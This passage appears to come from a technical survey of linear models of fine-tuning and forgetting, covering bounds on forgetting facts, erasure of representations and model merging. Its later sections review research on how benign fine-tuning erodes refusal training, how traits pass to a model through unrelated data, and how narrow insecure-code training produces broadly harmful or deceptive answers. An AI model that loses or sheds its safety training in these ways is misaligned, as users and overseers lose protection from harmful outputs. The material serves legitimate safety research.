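A strong penalty brings the network slightly closer to its linearization, and penalties up to 10 reduce accuracy only a little. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 reduces the weight change by 87% but the gap between the network and its linearization by only 18%, and penalties from 0.1 to 2 widen the gap. If the gap came only from the second-order term that linearization omits, it would shrink with the square of the weight change. Part of the gap may arise because the linearized model is trained separately and ends at different weights.

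The paper also uses the kernel's condition number to predict target performance. This is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both, for the kernel computed on 32 training examples. When LoRA changes the same layers in every task, tasks with a higher condition number generally end with a higher training loss. Within a task, the condition number predicts performance much less well. On a set of film reviews, it ranges from 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights LoRA changes, while accuracy stays between 89.49% and 89.56%. None of these measurements is on the source task, so they don't show whether the kernel predicts forgetting.

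### Predicting whether a model forgets a fact

*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) directly tests linear predictions of forgetting on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Su and Zhang taught each model 320 invented associations between a name and one of four labels, chose 64 of them as facts to protect, and then fine-tuned the model on 128 new associations. In other runs, the protected facts were true statements the model had learned in pretraining, and they fine-tuned the model on false statements about other subjects. They used LoRA with plain stochastic gradient descent, usually for 40 steps.

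A protected fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. The margin is checked every ten steps, and a fact counts as forgotten if its margin is below zero at any check.

They build their linear model from repeated fine-tuning runs instead of using the kernel formula. They first complete one fine-tuning run, the reference run, and record the margins $m_t$. They then repeat it with the same examples in the same order, but make a small change to the weights at step $s$ and measure how much each margin differs at a later step $t$. Repeating this for eight directions in weight space gives the response coefficients $q_{t,s}$. A small weight change $u$ along those directions at step $s$ should then change the margin at step $t$ by $q_{t,s}^\top u$. Training on the examples in a different order shifts the weights slightly from the reference run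 at every step, so the coefficients also give an estimate of how much the margins would vary under reordering.

The linear model is very accurate for small weight changes. In 15 test runs on six models, its predictions for new combinations of the eight directions correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting based on the linear model, each with a success criterion fixed in advance, failed on new data.

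| Prediction | Result on new data |
|---|---|
| How likely the model is to forget each fact | Mean error of 0.060, above the limit of 0.05; all errors were false alarms |
| Rotating artificial noise of fixed size changes the forgetting rate by 0.145 | It changed by 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.105 |
| The drift of the coefficients shows which facts the linear model predicts worst | Rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 |
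| Training histories that lead to equal margins have the same range of futures | The futures differed ($p$ = 0.00035) |
| Two directions in weight space determine how runs diverge | They predicted the amount of divergence but not its direction |

Some of these failures are weaker evidence against linearity than others. The first prediction narrowly missed its limit. The fourth could fail even in an exactly linear model, because two models with equal margins on 64 facts can still have different weights, and those differences affect later training.

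The main difficulty is that forgetting takes a much larger weight change than the linear model has been validated for. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the median margin was 0.71 and the median length of the coefficients was 0.50. The linear model therefore predicts that forgetting a typical fact takes a weight change of about 1.4. Su and Zhang validated it only for changes up to 0.08, about 18 times smaller, and its relative error there was already 37%. The random order of the examples alone moves the weights by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run leaves the validated range whether or not the language model forgets anything.

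They also prove that no local measurement can remove this difficulty. Two smooth systems can have the same values and any number of matching derivatives throughout a region, yet give any two different probabilities for an event that depends on what happens outside that region.

#### Bounding the probability of forgetting

A less ambitious use of the linear model is to bound the probability that a margin ever comes close to zero. Let $a$ be the smallest distance between the reference margin and a boundary at 0.01. The linear margin in a new run is

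$$m_t + \sum_{s<t} \eta\,q_{t,s}^\top \xi_s,$$

where $\xi_s$ is the random part of the gradient at step $s$. The proof replaces $q_{t,s}$ by $q_{T,s}$, the coefficients for the final step $T$, which turns the sum into a running total whose next change is zero on average. Standard inequalities limit how far such a total can stray. Since the training procedure caps the length of each gradient at 1, the replacement changes the margin by at most

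$$R = 2\eta\,\max_t \sum_{s<t} \|q_{t,s} - q_{T,s}\|.$$

So $R$ measures how much the response coefficients change during the run. With $V$ as a cautious estimate of the variance of the total and $c$ as the largest effect of a single step, the probability that the linear margin crosses the boundary is, for $R < a$, at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\big(V + c\,(a-R)/3\big)}\right).$$

For example, let $a = 0.7$, $V = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$. The bound is about 0.00000006 if $R = 0$, 0.00008 if $R = 0.2$ and 0.63 if $R = 0.6$. If $R$ is 0.7 or more, there is no bound.

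Su and Zhang certify a fact as safe if its bound is below 0.05. They then repeat the fine-tuning, usually 32 times with different example orders, and count a violation if the model forgets the fact significantly more often than its bound. The table covers 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, and excludes facts that the model already forgot in the reference run.

| Rule | Facts certified | Combinations with a violation | Times forgotten |
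|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified bound, with $R$ set to 0 | 81.0% | 14 | 344 in 118,928 |
| Separate coefficients for each step, without $R$ | 74.5% | 5 | 188 in 109,264 |
| Complete bound | 23.8% | 0 | 0 in 34,256 |
| Certify every fact with $R < a$ | 31.0% | 0 | 0 in 44,976 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all with $R \ge a$. In such cases, the term that the simplified bound leaves out could by itself move the margin to the boundary, which is a reason not to trust the bound there but does not explain the failures. Using separate coefficients for each step removes the need for $R$, and this version still failed on 14 facts, all with $R \ge a$. On the 34 facts, the final margin varied across runs by a median of 14.6 times as much as the linear model predicted, compared with 1.6 times for facts with $R < a$. When $R$ is high, the effect of a weight change depends strongly on how far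 training has progressed, so coefficients measured along one run predict other runs poorly.

$R$ can be high even when the linear model holds. In exact linear regression, a weight change $u$ made at step $s$ has shrunk to $(I-\eta H)^{t-s}u$ by step $t$, so the coefficients still vary with $t$. Most facts with $R \ge a$ survived every run. The ratio $R/a$ also rises when $a$ is small, and a model is more likely to forget a fact whose margin is close to zero anyway. A rule that ignores $R$ and certifies every fact with $a \ge 0.66$ also had no violations, but in the 71 combinations tested after the rules were in place, it certified 12% of facts, compared with 19% for the complete bound.

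Su and Zhang noticed the pattern after seeing part of their results, so they tested it again on 43 new combinations. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on only three facts, all with $R \ge a$, which is too few to show much about where failures occur. The test for a single fact is also weak, because a fact with a bound of 0.05 counts as a violation only if the model forgets it in at least 8 of 32 runs. The pooled counts in the table are stronger evidence that the certified facts are safe. Their safety is still an empirical finding, because the proof covers the linear margin and not the model's own margin.

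The linear model predicts only the part of forgetting that varies between runs. The reference run, which is itself a complete fine-tuning run, already measures the typical course of each margin. The extra measurements take as much compute as 38 fine-tuning runs of 40 steps, or 68 runs of 80 steps. A developer who instead repeats the run 59 times without losing a given fact can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of losing that fact in a run is below 5%.

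These results also depend on plain gradient descent. Doubling a weight change roughly doubled its effect on the margins throughout the run with gradient descent, but only for about the first ten steps with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, is untested.

### Suppressed behaviour and erased representations

A model with a negative margin prefers a wrong answer, but it may still have the information behind the right one. In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, described earlier, models stopped producing the omitted rules long before they lost the ability to interpret them.

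Each sequence in these experiments has 16 tokens, which form the bottom row of a tree with four levels of rules. In the main setting, each symbol has six interchangeable rules for expanding into a pair of lower-level symbols, and the fine-tuning data keep three of the six. To test the representations, Luo and colleagues replaced a kept rule in the preceding text with a deleted one of the same meaning. The swap barely changed the model's internal representation, even long after the model had stopped using the deleted rules itself. After the swap, the model still predicted the next token almost as well as the fine-tuning grammar allows.

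#### What fixed features explain

To explain the fast timescale, they consider a model that already has a feature vector $\phi_h$ for each hidden symbol $h$, with the vectors of different symbols at right angles. Fine-tuning trains only a linear output layer on top. Its first step changes the score of each possible next token $y$ in proportion to

$$\eta\,\big[p_{\text{ft}}(y\mid h) - p_{\text{pre}}(y\mid h)\big],$$

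the difference between the token's probability in the fine-tuning data and in the pretraining data. With $v$ symbols, $m$ rules per symbol and $m_k$ of them kept, the typical size of this difference for rules at level $\ell$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac1v\left(\frac{1}{m_k^{\ell}} - \frac{1}{m^{\ell}}\right)}.$$

A higher-level rule can produce more distinct tokens, so deleting it changes each token's probability less. If $m_k$ is much smaller than $m$, the number of steps needed to suppress a rule should grow like $m_k^{\ell/2}$. Dividing the step count by this factor makes the measured curves for the four levels line up. With three of six rules kept, the factor predicts that suppressing a top-level rule takes 5.2 times as many steps as suppressing a bottom-level one, while the full formula above predicts 3.8 times as many.

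Luo and colleagues also linearized the transformer around its pretrained weights and trained this version with Adam on the same data for 100,000 steps to compare it with the full model. At the bottom level, both models began to drop the deleted rules at the same time. At the three higher levels, the linearized model was slower, and only the full model followed the $m_k^{\ell/2}$ rule across all levels.

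The linear argument therefore gives the right dependence for the full network even at levels where an actual linearized network behaves differently. The researchers note that the argument's assumptions hold only for the bottom level. Predictions at higher levels depend on nonlinear combinations of hidden symbols, and by the time those levels change, adaptation at the bottom has already altered the loss. The researchers do not explain why the rule still works at those levels, so the curve may be correct for another reason.

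#### How representations wear away

A linearized network cannot describe the slow loss of representations, because its features never change. In the full network, this loss depends on how far the weights drift, and Rofin and colleagues found that high learning rates also rotate the features further. When Luo and colleagues added a pull toward the pretrained weights, the models suppressed the deleted rules just as quickly, but their representations lasted longer or did not decay. Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights can thus preserve a model's ability to represent rules it no longer follows. A strong enough pull toward zero made the representations decay sooner.

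They then retrained fine-tuned models on the complete grammar. Models from the period between the two timescales recovered the upper three levels of rules faster than a new network learned them. Models from after the representations had decayed kept this advantage only for the top level. But relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the representations were erased. This test used a single random seed.

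When prompted with the first half of a sequence that contained deleted rules, the fine-tuned model continued almost entirely with kept ones. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which other prompts recovered suppressed abilities in large language models, so the grammar may be too simple to show this recovery.

In a bilingual experiment, a model that had stopped writing French recovered it almost immediately if retraining began early, but much more slowly once its representations of French had deteriorated. English and Turkish, which have less in common, gave similar results. In two public code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned to use particular formatting, this separation between lost output and deteriorated representations appeared only in some cases.

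#### Earlier evidence from image models

Researchers studying image models found this difference earlier by fitting new linear classifiers to a network's features. Davari and colleagues argued in 2022 that a network can lose accuracy without losing a comparable amount of information. In *Adaptive Retention & Correction* (2024), Chen, Goldblum and colleagues trained six pretrained image networks on ten tasks in sequence, without keeping any old data. After each task, they froze the features and fitted a new linear layer for the earlier tasks. The accuracy with this layer was close to that from training on all tasks together, so they attribute most of the forgetting to the original final layer, which assigns old images to the newest classes.

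Testing a network by fitting a new linear layer to its features can overstate what it has retained. The layer learns from labelled examples of the old task, and pretraining alone may have made the features good enough for that task. Luo and colleagues use a stricter version, fitting the layer only on sequences with kept rules and testing it on sequences with deleted ones. The layer succeeds only if the network still represents both kinds of sequence in the same way.

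### Where to take the derivative

A linear approximation also depends on the weights at which one takes the derivative. The choice matters in model merging, which combines several networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights $\theta_0$. A common method adds up their weight changes. Let $\theta_A$ be the weights after fine-tuning on task A, and let $\tau_B = \theta_B - \theta_0$ be the change from fine-tuning on task B. Adding a fraction $\alpha$ of $\tau_B$ to $\theta_A$ changes the outputs on task A by approximately

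$$\alpha\,J_A(\theta_A)\,\tau_B,$$

where $J_A(\theta_A)$ holds the derivatives of task A's outputs at $\theta_A$. The result can be forgetting of task A without any further training on it.

In an exactly linearized network, the derivatives are the same at all weights, so $J_A(\theta_0)$ would work equally well, but in a real network they change with the weights. For example, if $f = abx$ and the pretrained weights are $(a,b) = (2,1)$, raising $b$ by 0.1 adds $0.2x$ to the output. After fine-tuning on task A raises $a$ to 3, the same change to $b$ adds $0.3x$.

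Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested how much the predictions depend on where the derivatives are taken. They used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and fine-tuned it on six image-classification tasks. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the predicted and actual changes in the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 when the derivatives were taken at $\theta_A$ and 0.12 at $\theta_0$. The prediction from $\theta_A$ correctly identified 82% of the images whose predicted class changed. Its error for task accuracy was 0.13 percentage points, half the error from assuming no change.

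The derivatives change mainly along the path that fine-tuning on task A has taken, and the distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_A$ does not explain the failure. Derivatives from a point as far from $\theta_A$ as $\theta_0$ is, but in a random direction, predicted the change almost as well as those from $\theta_A$, with a cosine of 0.945. Tilting that direction by 45° toward $\theta_0$ reduced the cosine to 0.35.

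They also change early in fine-tuning. Hidekel and Raviv computed the response of task A's outputs to $\tau_B$ at successive steps of fine-tuning on task A. The response's direction had turned by 45° after a median of 16 steps and settled by step 50, when the weights had moved only about a fifth of their final distance. Its size hardly changed. Responses to random weight changes turned over the same steps, so a kernel computed at the pretrained weights would be out of date for most of a fine-tuning run like this.

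For language models fine-tuned with LoRA, the pretrained derivatives were more useful in some cases. The table gives the cosine between the predicted and actual changes.

| Model | Derivatives at the fine-tuned weights | Derivatives at the pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (images) | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.92 | 0.23–0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.97–0.98 | 0.53–0.54 |

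The language results come from small pilot studies, which tested only two pairs of tasks on the largest model. These studies measured the models' predictions on given text, but the same method did not identify which freely generated answers would get worse.

Even at the right starting point, the approximation is accurate only near that point. For complete merges of the six image models, predictions using derivatives at $\theta_A$ alone had cosines between 0.67 and 0.79 and missed a task's accuracy by 3.5 to 11.8 points, depending on the merging method. Using derivatives from two points along the path to the merged weights raised the cosine to at least 0.96 and reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points.

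Hidekel and Raviv also used the derivatives to adjust the share of each weight change included in a merge. They computed the derivatives at the current merged weights, adjusted the shares, and recomputed the derivatives at the new merged weights. For one common merging method, this raised average accuracy on the six image tasks by 3.1 points. The same procedure with derivatives from the pretrained weights lowered it by 3.8 points.

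## What the linear results allow one to say about safety training

One can apply the linear results to safety by treating safety training as the source task and any later fine-tuning as the target task. The weights $w_S$ are then those of the safety-trained model, and forgetting is the loss of safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the main work so far to use this mapping. This group is different from the Springer and colleagues who studied overtraining.

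### What the mapping assumes

Springer, Lee and colleagues measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals, over a fixed distribution of prompts. They assume that the safety-trained model reproduces the ideal answers exactly, so it minimizes the safety loss. A small weight change $\Delta$ then raises that loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\,\Delta$, as in linear regression. The Fisher information matrix $G$ measures how strongly each weight change alters the model's probabilities on the safety prompts. In an appendix, they weaken the assumption and require only that the safety loss rise at least this fast near the starting weights.

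A real assistant is unlikely to be at this minimum, because developers train it to be helpful as well as safe. Suppose training minimizes the sum of a safety loss and a helpfulness loss. At the minimum of the sum, the two gradients cancel, so $\nabla L_{\text{help}} = -\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$. If later fine-tuning data resemble the helpfulness data, the earlier first-order formula implies that one small step raises the safety loss by about $\eta\,\|\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\|^2$. Safety then declines in proportion to the number of steps, even though the data are harmless. From a minimum of the safety loss alone, the decline would start more slowly, following the $t^2$ law.

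### How much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on data without harmful content can greatly weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary instructions with answers. They tested each model as released and after additional safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

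| Model and added safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
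| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

General knowledge declined less. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, MMLU accuracy fell from 69% to 55% in the released Llama model and from 74% to 70% in the released Qwen model.

The damage varies with the model and the data. Springer, Lee and colleagues rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama-3.2-3B's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama's score was 1.10, no higher than before training, so their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is too strong. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on the same kind of mathematics problems substantially damaged safety in two other models, though less than training on harmful data did.

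Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations, including safety training that affects only the first words of an answer, safety that depends on a small number of weights, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data.

### Why an orthogonal first step does not guarantee safety

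One argument suggests that fine-tuning on a harmless task should hardly affect safety. Experiments indicate that safety depends on a small number of directions in weight space. A random direction among $n$ weights has, on average, a share $d/n$ of its squared length inside any $d$-dimensional subspace. With a billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, that share is one in a million. If an update for an unrelated task is like a random direction, it should be almost orthogonal to the directions safety depends on.

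Fine-tuning updates aren't random, however, and even an exactly orthogonal first update is not enough. For small steps, with $\tau = \eta t$ and $\delta = w_T - w_S$, expanding the exact solution gives

$$w_t - w_S \approx \tau H\delta - \tfrac12\tau^2H^2\delta.$$

The first term is the initial direction of movement. Suppose it avoids every direction the safety loss is sensitive to, so that $GH\delta = 0$. The second term need not avoid them, and the safety loss then rises by about

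$$\frac{\tau^4}{8}\,(H^2\delta)^\top G\,(H^2\delta).$$

The weights enter the sensitive directions in proportion to $t^2$, and the loss is quadratic in that movement, so it grows like $t^4$.

For example, suppose the safety loss depends only on the second of two weights and has curvature 1 in that weight. In the target data, both inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and fitting the target task requires weight changes of $\delta = (1, -0.5)$. The second weight starts too high for the target task, so training pushes it down. But the first weight starts too low, and because the inputs are correlated, this pushes the second weight up equally. The second weight therefore doesn't move at first. As the first weight rises, the upward push fades and the second weight begins to fall.

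| Training time $\tau$ | Share of the full target gain | Rise in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 0.0000015 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.000022 |
| 0.4 | 42% | 0.00027 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.0051 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.028 |
| 5 | over 99% | 0.096 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.125 |

Doubling the training time from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the damage by 14, close to the predicted 16. At time 0.2, fine-tuning has achieved a quarter of its gain on the target task, and safety looks unaffected.

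The argument for safety does hold under a stronger condition. If $G$ and $H$ share their eigenvectors, each direction evolves separately, and an update that starts orthogonal stays orthogonal. The same is true if no target input has a component in the sensitive directions, so that $GH = 0$. A developer would therefore have to check the whole target dataset, since the initial average gradient can be orthogonal simply because contributions from different examples cancel.

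#### The quartic law and changing curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues derive the same fourth-power growth for neural networks. Their theorem requires what they call the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts: the safety loss is steep in only a few directions, the first fine-tuning gradient is nearly orthogonal to those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into them. If $g$ is the fine-tuning gradient and $P$ projects onto the steep directions, the last part requires

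$$\|G^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\| \ge \gamma$$

at the starting weights, for some positive $\gamma$.

In linear regression, $g = -H\delta$ and $\nabla g = H$, so this expression measures how far $H^2\delta$ extends into the sensitive directions. The bound is then the formula above, with a safety loss of at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. The mechanism therefore works even when curvature is constant. Gradient descent in a fixed quadratic bowl follows a straight line only if it starts along an eigenvector or if every direction it moves in is equally steep. In the two-weight example, the path bends although $G$ and $H$ never change. The paper's informal explanation suggests instead that, with constant curvature, the path would be straight and an orthogonal start would remain orthogonal. When Springer, Lee and colleagues allow the sensitive directions to rotate, the rotation enters their proof as an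 error term, and the law holds only if the bending is strong enough to outweigh it.

Changing curvature does matter for the paper's criticism of existing defences. Some defences remove the component of each update that lies in safety-sensitive directions, and the paper argues that this protects the model only temporarily. In linear regression, removing that component from every step keeps the safety loss exactly constant, so such a defence can fail only if the developer has identified the wrong directions or the directions change during training.

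The evidence for the fourth power is thin. The proof for networks subtracts an error of order $t^3$, which could exceed a $t^4$ term early in training. This error vanishes if the safety loss is exactly quadratic, so the law is most secure in the linear model. If the first gradient has even a small component in the sensitive directions, damage of order $t^2$ dominates at the start. Springer, Lee and colleagues say the law explains why safety seems to collapse suddenly, but they didn't measure how the damage grows over time. A refusal rate can also fall suddenly while the loss changes smoothly, because many answers may switch from refusal to compliance at about the same point.

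Their experiments test other parts of the theory. The estimated Fisher matrix was steep in only a few directions. They also used the actual weight changes to compute $\Delta^\top G\Delta$, which is twice the linear model's prediction of forgetting. After full fine-tuning, this score was generally higher for datasets that damaged safety more, but it did not identify one harmful selection of ordinary instructions. After LoRA, it had no clear relation to harmfulness. The paper recommends the score for assessing risk in advance, but computing it requires completing the fine-tuning run.

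### Conflicting gradients and the routing explanation

Another explanation is that a few unusual examples in an otherwise harmless dataset have gradients that directly oppose the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 instructions that two earlier methods rated as conflicting least with safety. One method ranks examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of openly harmful data.

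| Llama model and added safety examples | 100 random examples | Least conflict, method A | Least conflict, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

The figures are again percentages of unsafe answers. Avoiding conflict usually reduced the damage but never prevented it, so Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but isn't necessary for it. The result shows that the collapse doesn't require unusual examples. But "least conflict" is relative to the rest of the dataset. Every example in the dataset rewards the model for doing as asked, and choosing among them wouldn't remove a conflict they all share.

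The linear model also predicts damage to safety when the fine-tuning and safety gradients do not initially conflict, because the safety gradient is zero at the safety optimum. These results therefore count against a first-order explanation, but not against the linear model as a whole.

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training teaches the model to connect its internal recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this connection near the output. They estimated the Fisher matrix from the gradients of the log-probability of refusals. Safety training reduced the matrix's largest eigenvalues by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 examples then raised the largest eigenvalue in one part of the last layer by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for a set of science questions.

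$G$ could not change this way in linear regression, but it could in a linear classifier with fixed features. If the classifier refuses with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)\,x$, and its square shrinks as the model becomes more certain. When $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the estimated curvature rises a hundredfold. Weaker refusals could therefore have caused the measured sharpening, rather than the reverse, although this doesn't explain why the sharpening is concentrated in the last layer.

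In a further experiment, copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in preference for refusal. This is only weak evidence that the last layer caused the difference, because its activations almost completely determine the next word, wherever in the network the change occurred.

Guo and colleagues also found that refusals are easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In one Llama model, starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without retraining. They take this as evidence that the relevant representations survive, which fits the earlier findings on suppression without erasure. Quick recovery alone is less conclusive, because a linear model whose damage lies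 in ten directions can also be repaired with ten well-chosen examples.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can also change a model through data that seem unrelated to the change. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model trained on data generated by a teacher model could pick up the teacher's preference for a particular animal, even after they had filtered every reference to the animal from the data. They call this subliminal learning. The same process could in principle pass on an unsafe trait through data that look harmless.

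Their theorem concerns a teacher and a student that start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Its core follows from the linearized network. Let $\Delta_T$ be the teacher's weight change and $J$ the derivatives of the outputs on the student's training inputs. Measured from the common start, the teacher's outputs differ by $J\Delta_T$, so one student step on the squared error is

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S^\top\Delta_T = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

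The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs. If the teacher took a single gradient step on a loss that measures the trait, then to first order the student's step lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyze a network with two output layers on top of shared features. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits with one output layer, and the student learns to copy only the teacher's other output layer, on random noise. The student still classifies digits better than chance. Training one output layer can affect the other only through the shared layers, so plain linear regression with separate outputs, which has no shared layers, would predict no transfer. According to Li and colleagues, the number of copied outputs limits how much can transfer.

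#### How far the theorem extends

The theorem implies little about a full training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats it as a local result about the student's first update. As the teacher moves further from the starting weights, its signal becomes clearer at first, but the student may then recover a smaller share of the change.

The guarantee can fail for a fully trained teacher even in a linear model. Suppose a trait depends on two inputs with a correlation of −0.9, and the teacher has raised both of their weights by 1 to reach the minimum of the trait loss. The student can learn only the first change from its data. Copying it moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's but makes its behaviour less similar, raising its trait loss from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss rises because the effects of the teacher's two changes largely offset each other.

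Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that in the digit experiment the student's gradient stayed weakly aligned with the trait's gradient throughout training, and that this alignment contributed causally to the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) lists what a first-order account omits: the optimizer's rescaling of gradients, weight decay, changing derivatives and higher-order terms.

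Shared starting weights are sufficient for the theorem, but the effect can also occur without them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common in two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. The students trained on number sequences. The table gives the share of runs in which the student's preference for the animal exceeded every control model's, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those runs.

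| Shared by teacher and student | Pythia: share of runs | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: share of runs | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights, not pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Pretraining data, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

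For Pythia, "different pretraining data" means the same text in a different order. At least for language models, these results contradict Li and colleagues' claim that shared starting weights are strictly required.

A linear account allows for weak transfer between different models. In linear regression every model has the same features, so a student that copies a teacher never moves further from the teacher's weights, whatever weights it starts with. Shared starting weights matter in a network because they give both models the same features $J$. Models that learned from similar text may have partly similar features, but the account doesn't predict how large the resulting transfer will be, and without shared features it doesn't guarantee whether the transfer will be positive or negative.

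Some of the transfer may also come simply from how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, preserving only these frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. They also found transfer when they trained all weights with plain gradient descent, the optimizer the theorem concerns, although *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) had suggested that the effect needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

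### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the fine-tuning prompts presented the same insecure code as teaching material.

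Fine-tuning a linear model on insecure code can change its output on unrelated questions if pretraining has given it a broad feature that both activate. Suppose that each training example activates a broad feature, such as "this author means harm", with strength 3 and a feature specific to insecure code with strength 1. Fine-tuning has to raise the output by 1. The smallest weight change that does so adds 0.3 to the weight on the broad feature and 0.1 to the weight on the specific one, so the broad feature accounts for 90% of the rise. On an unrelated question that activates only the broad feature, also with strength 3, the output rises by 0.9. If the training prompts instead request insecure code for teaching, and don't activate the broad feature, only the weight on the specific feature changes and the output on the unrelated question stays the same.

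This agrees with work by Wang and others that *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes. They found that different harmful fine-tunes converge on a shared representation, and argue that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than a narrow one. However, the linear model takes the broad feature as given and doesn't explain why pretraining would produce it or why it would be so active on insecure code.

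Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested a first-order prediction on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. He computed how the first optimizer step would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers. Across groups of questions, this prediction correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change over up to 375 steps.

The same calculation did badly at identifying harmful data. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material, and an ordinary chat dataset pushed it harder than either. Judged answers didn't show the expected difference, with 1.8–5.2% misaligned after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the teaching version. The linear prediction can therefore identify questions that are easy to shift, but not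 the data that will make the model misaligned.

Nadaf also tested whether blocking a small set of directions prevents the damage. Removing a "persona" subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). In linear regression, projecting the gradients would have worked if the subspace contained every direction that affects misalignment. But Nadaf's subspace was a subspace of activations, and a network can change its activations through many different weights.

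#### The timing of the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. Misalignment appeared in GPT-4o but was consistent across random seeds in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Where it occurred in an open model, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment, so stopping there avoided the misalignment and kept most of the learning.

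The linear model predicts late damage, but the observed damage comes later than a single feature would explain. If one direction produced both effects, a model with 93% of its target gain would already have 54% of its eventual forgetting. The longer delay suggests that misalignment develops along a slower direction than the coding skill, or that the test missed the early growth of misalignment. A slower direction would be hard to reconcile with the example of the broad feature, which fine-tuning should learn quickly because it is so active on the training data. The comparison is rough because Schreiber and Goldstein measured task scores rather than losses.

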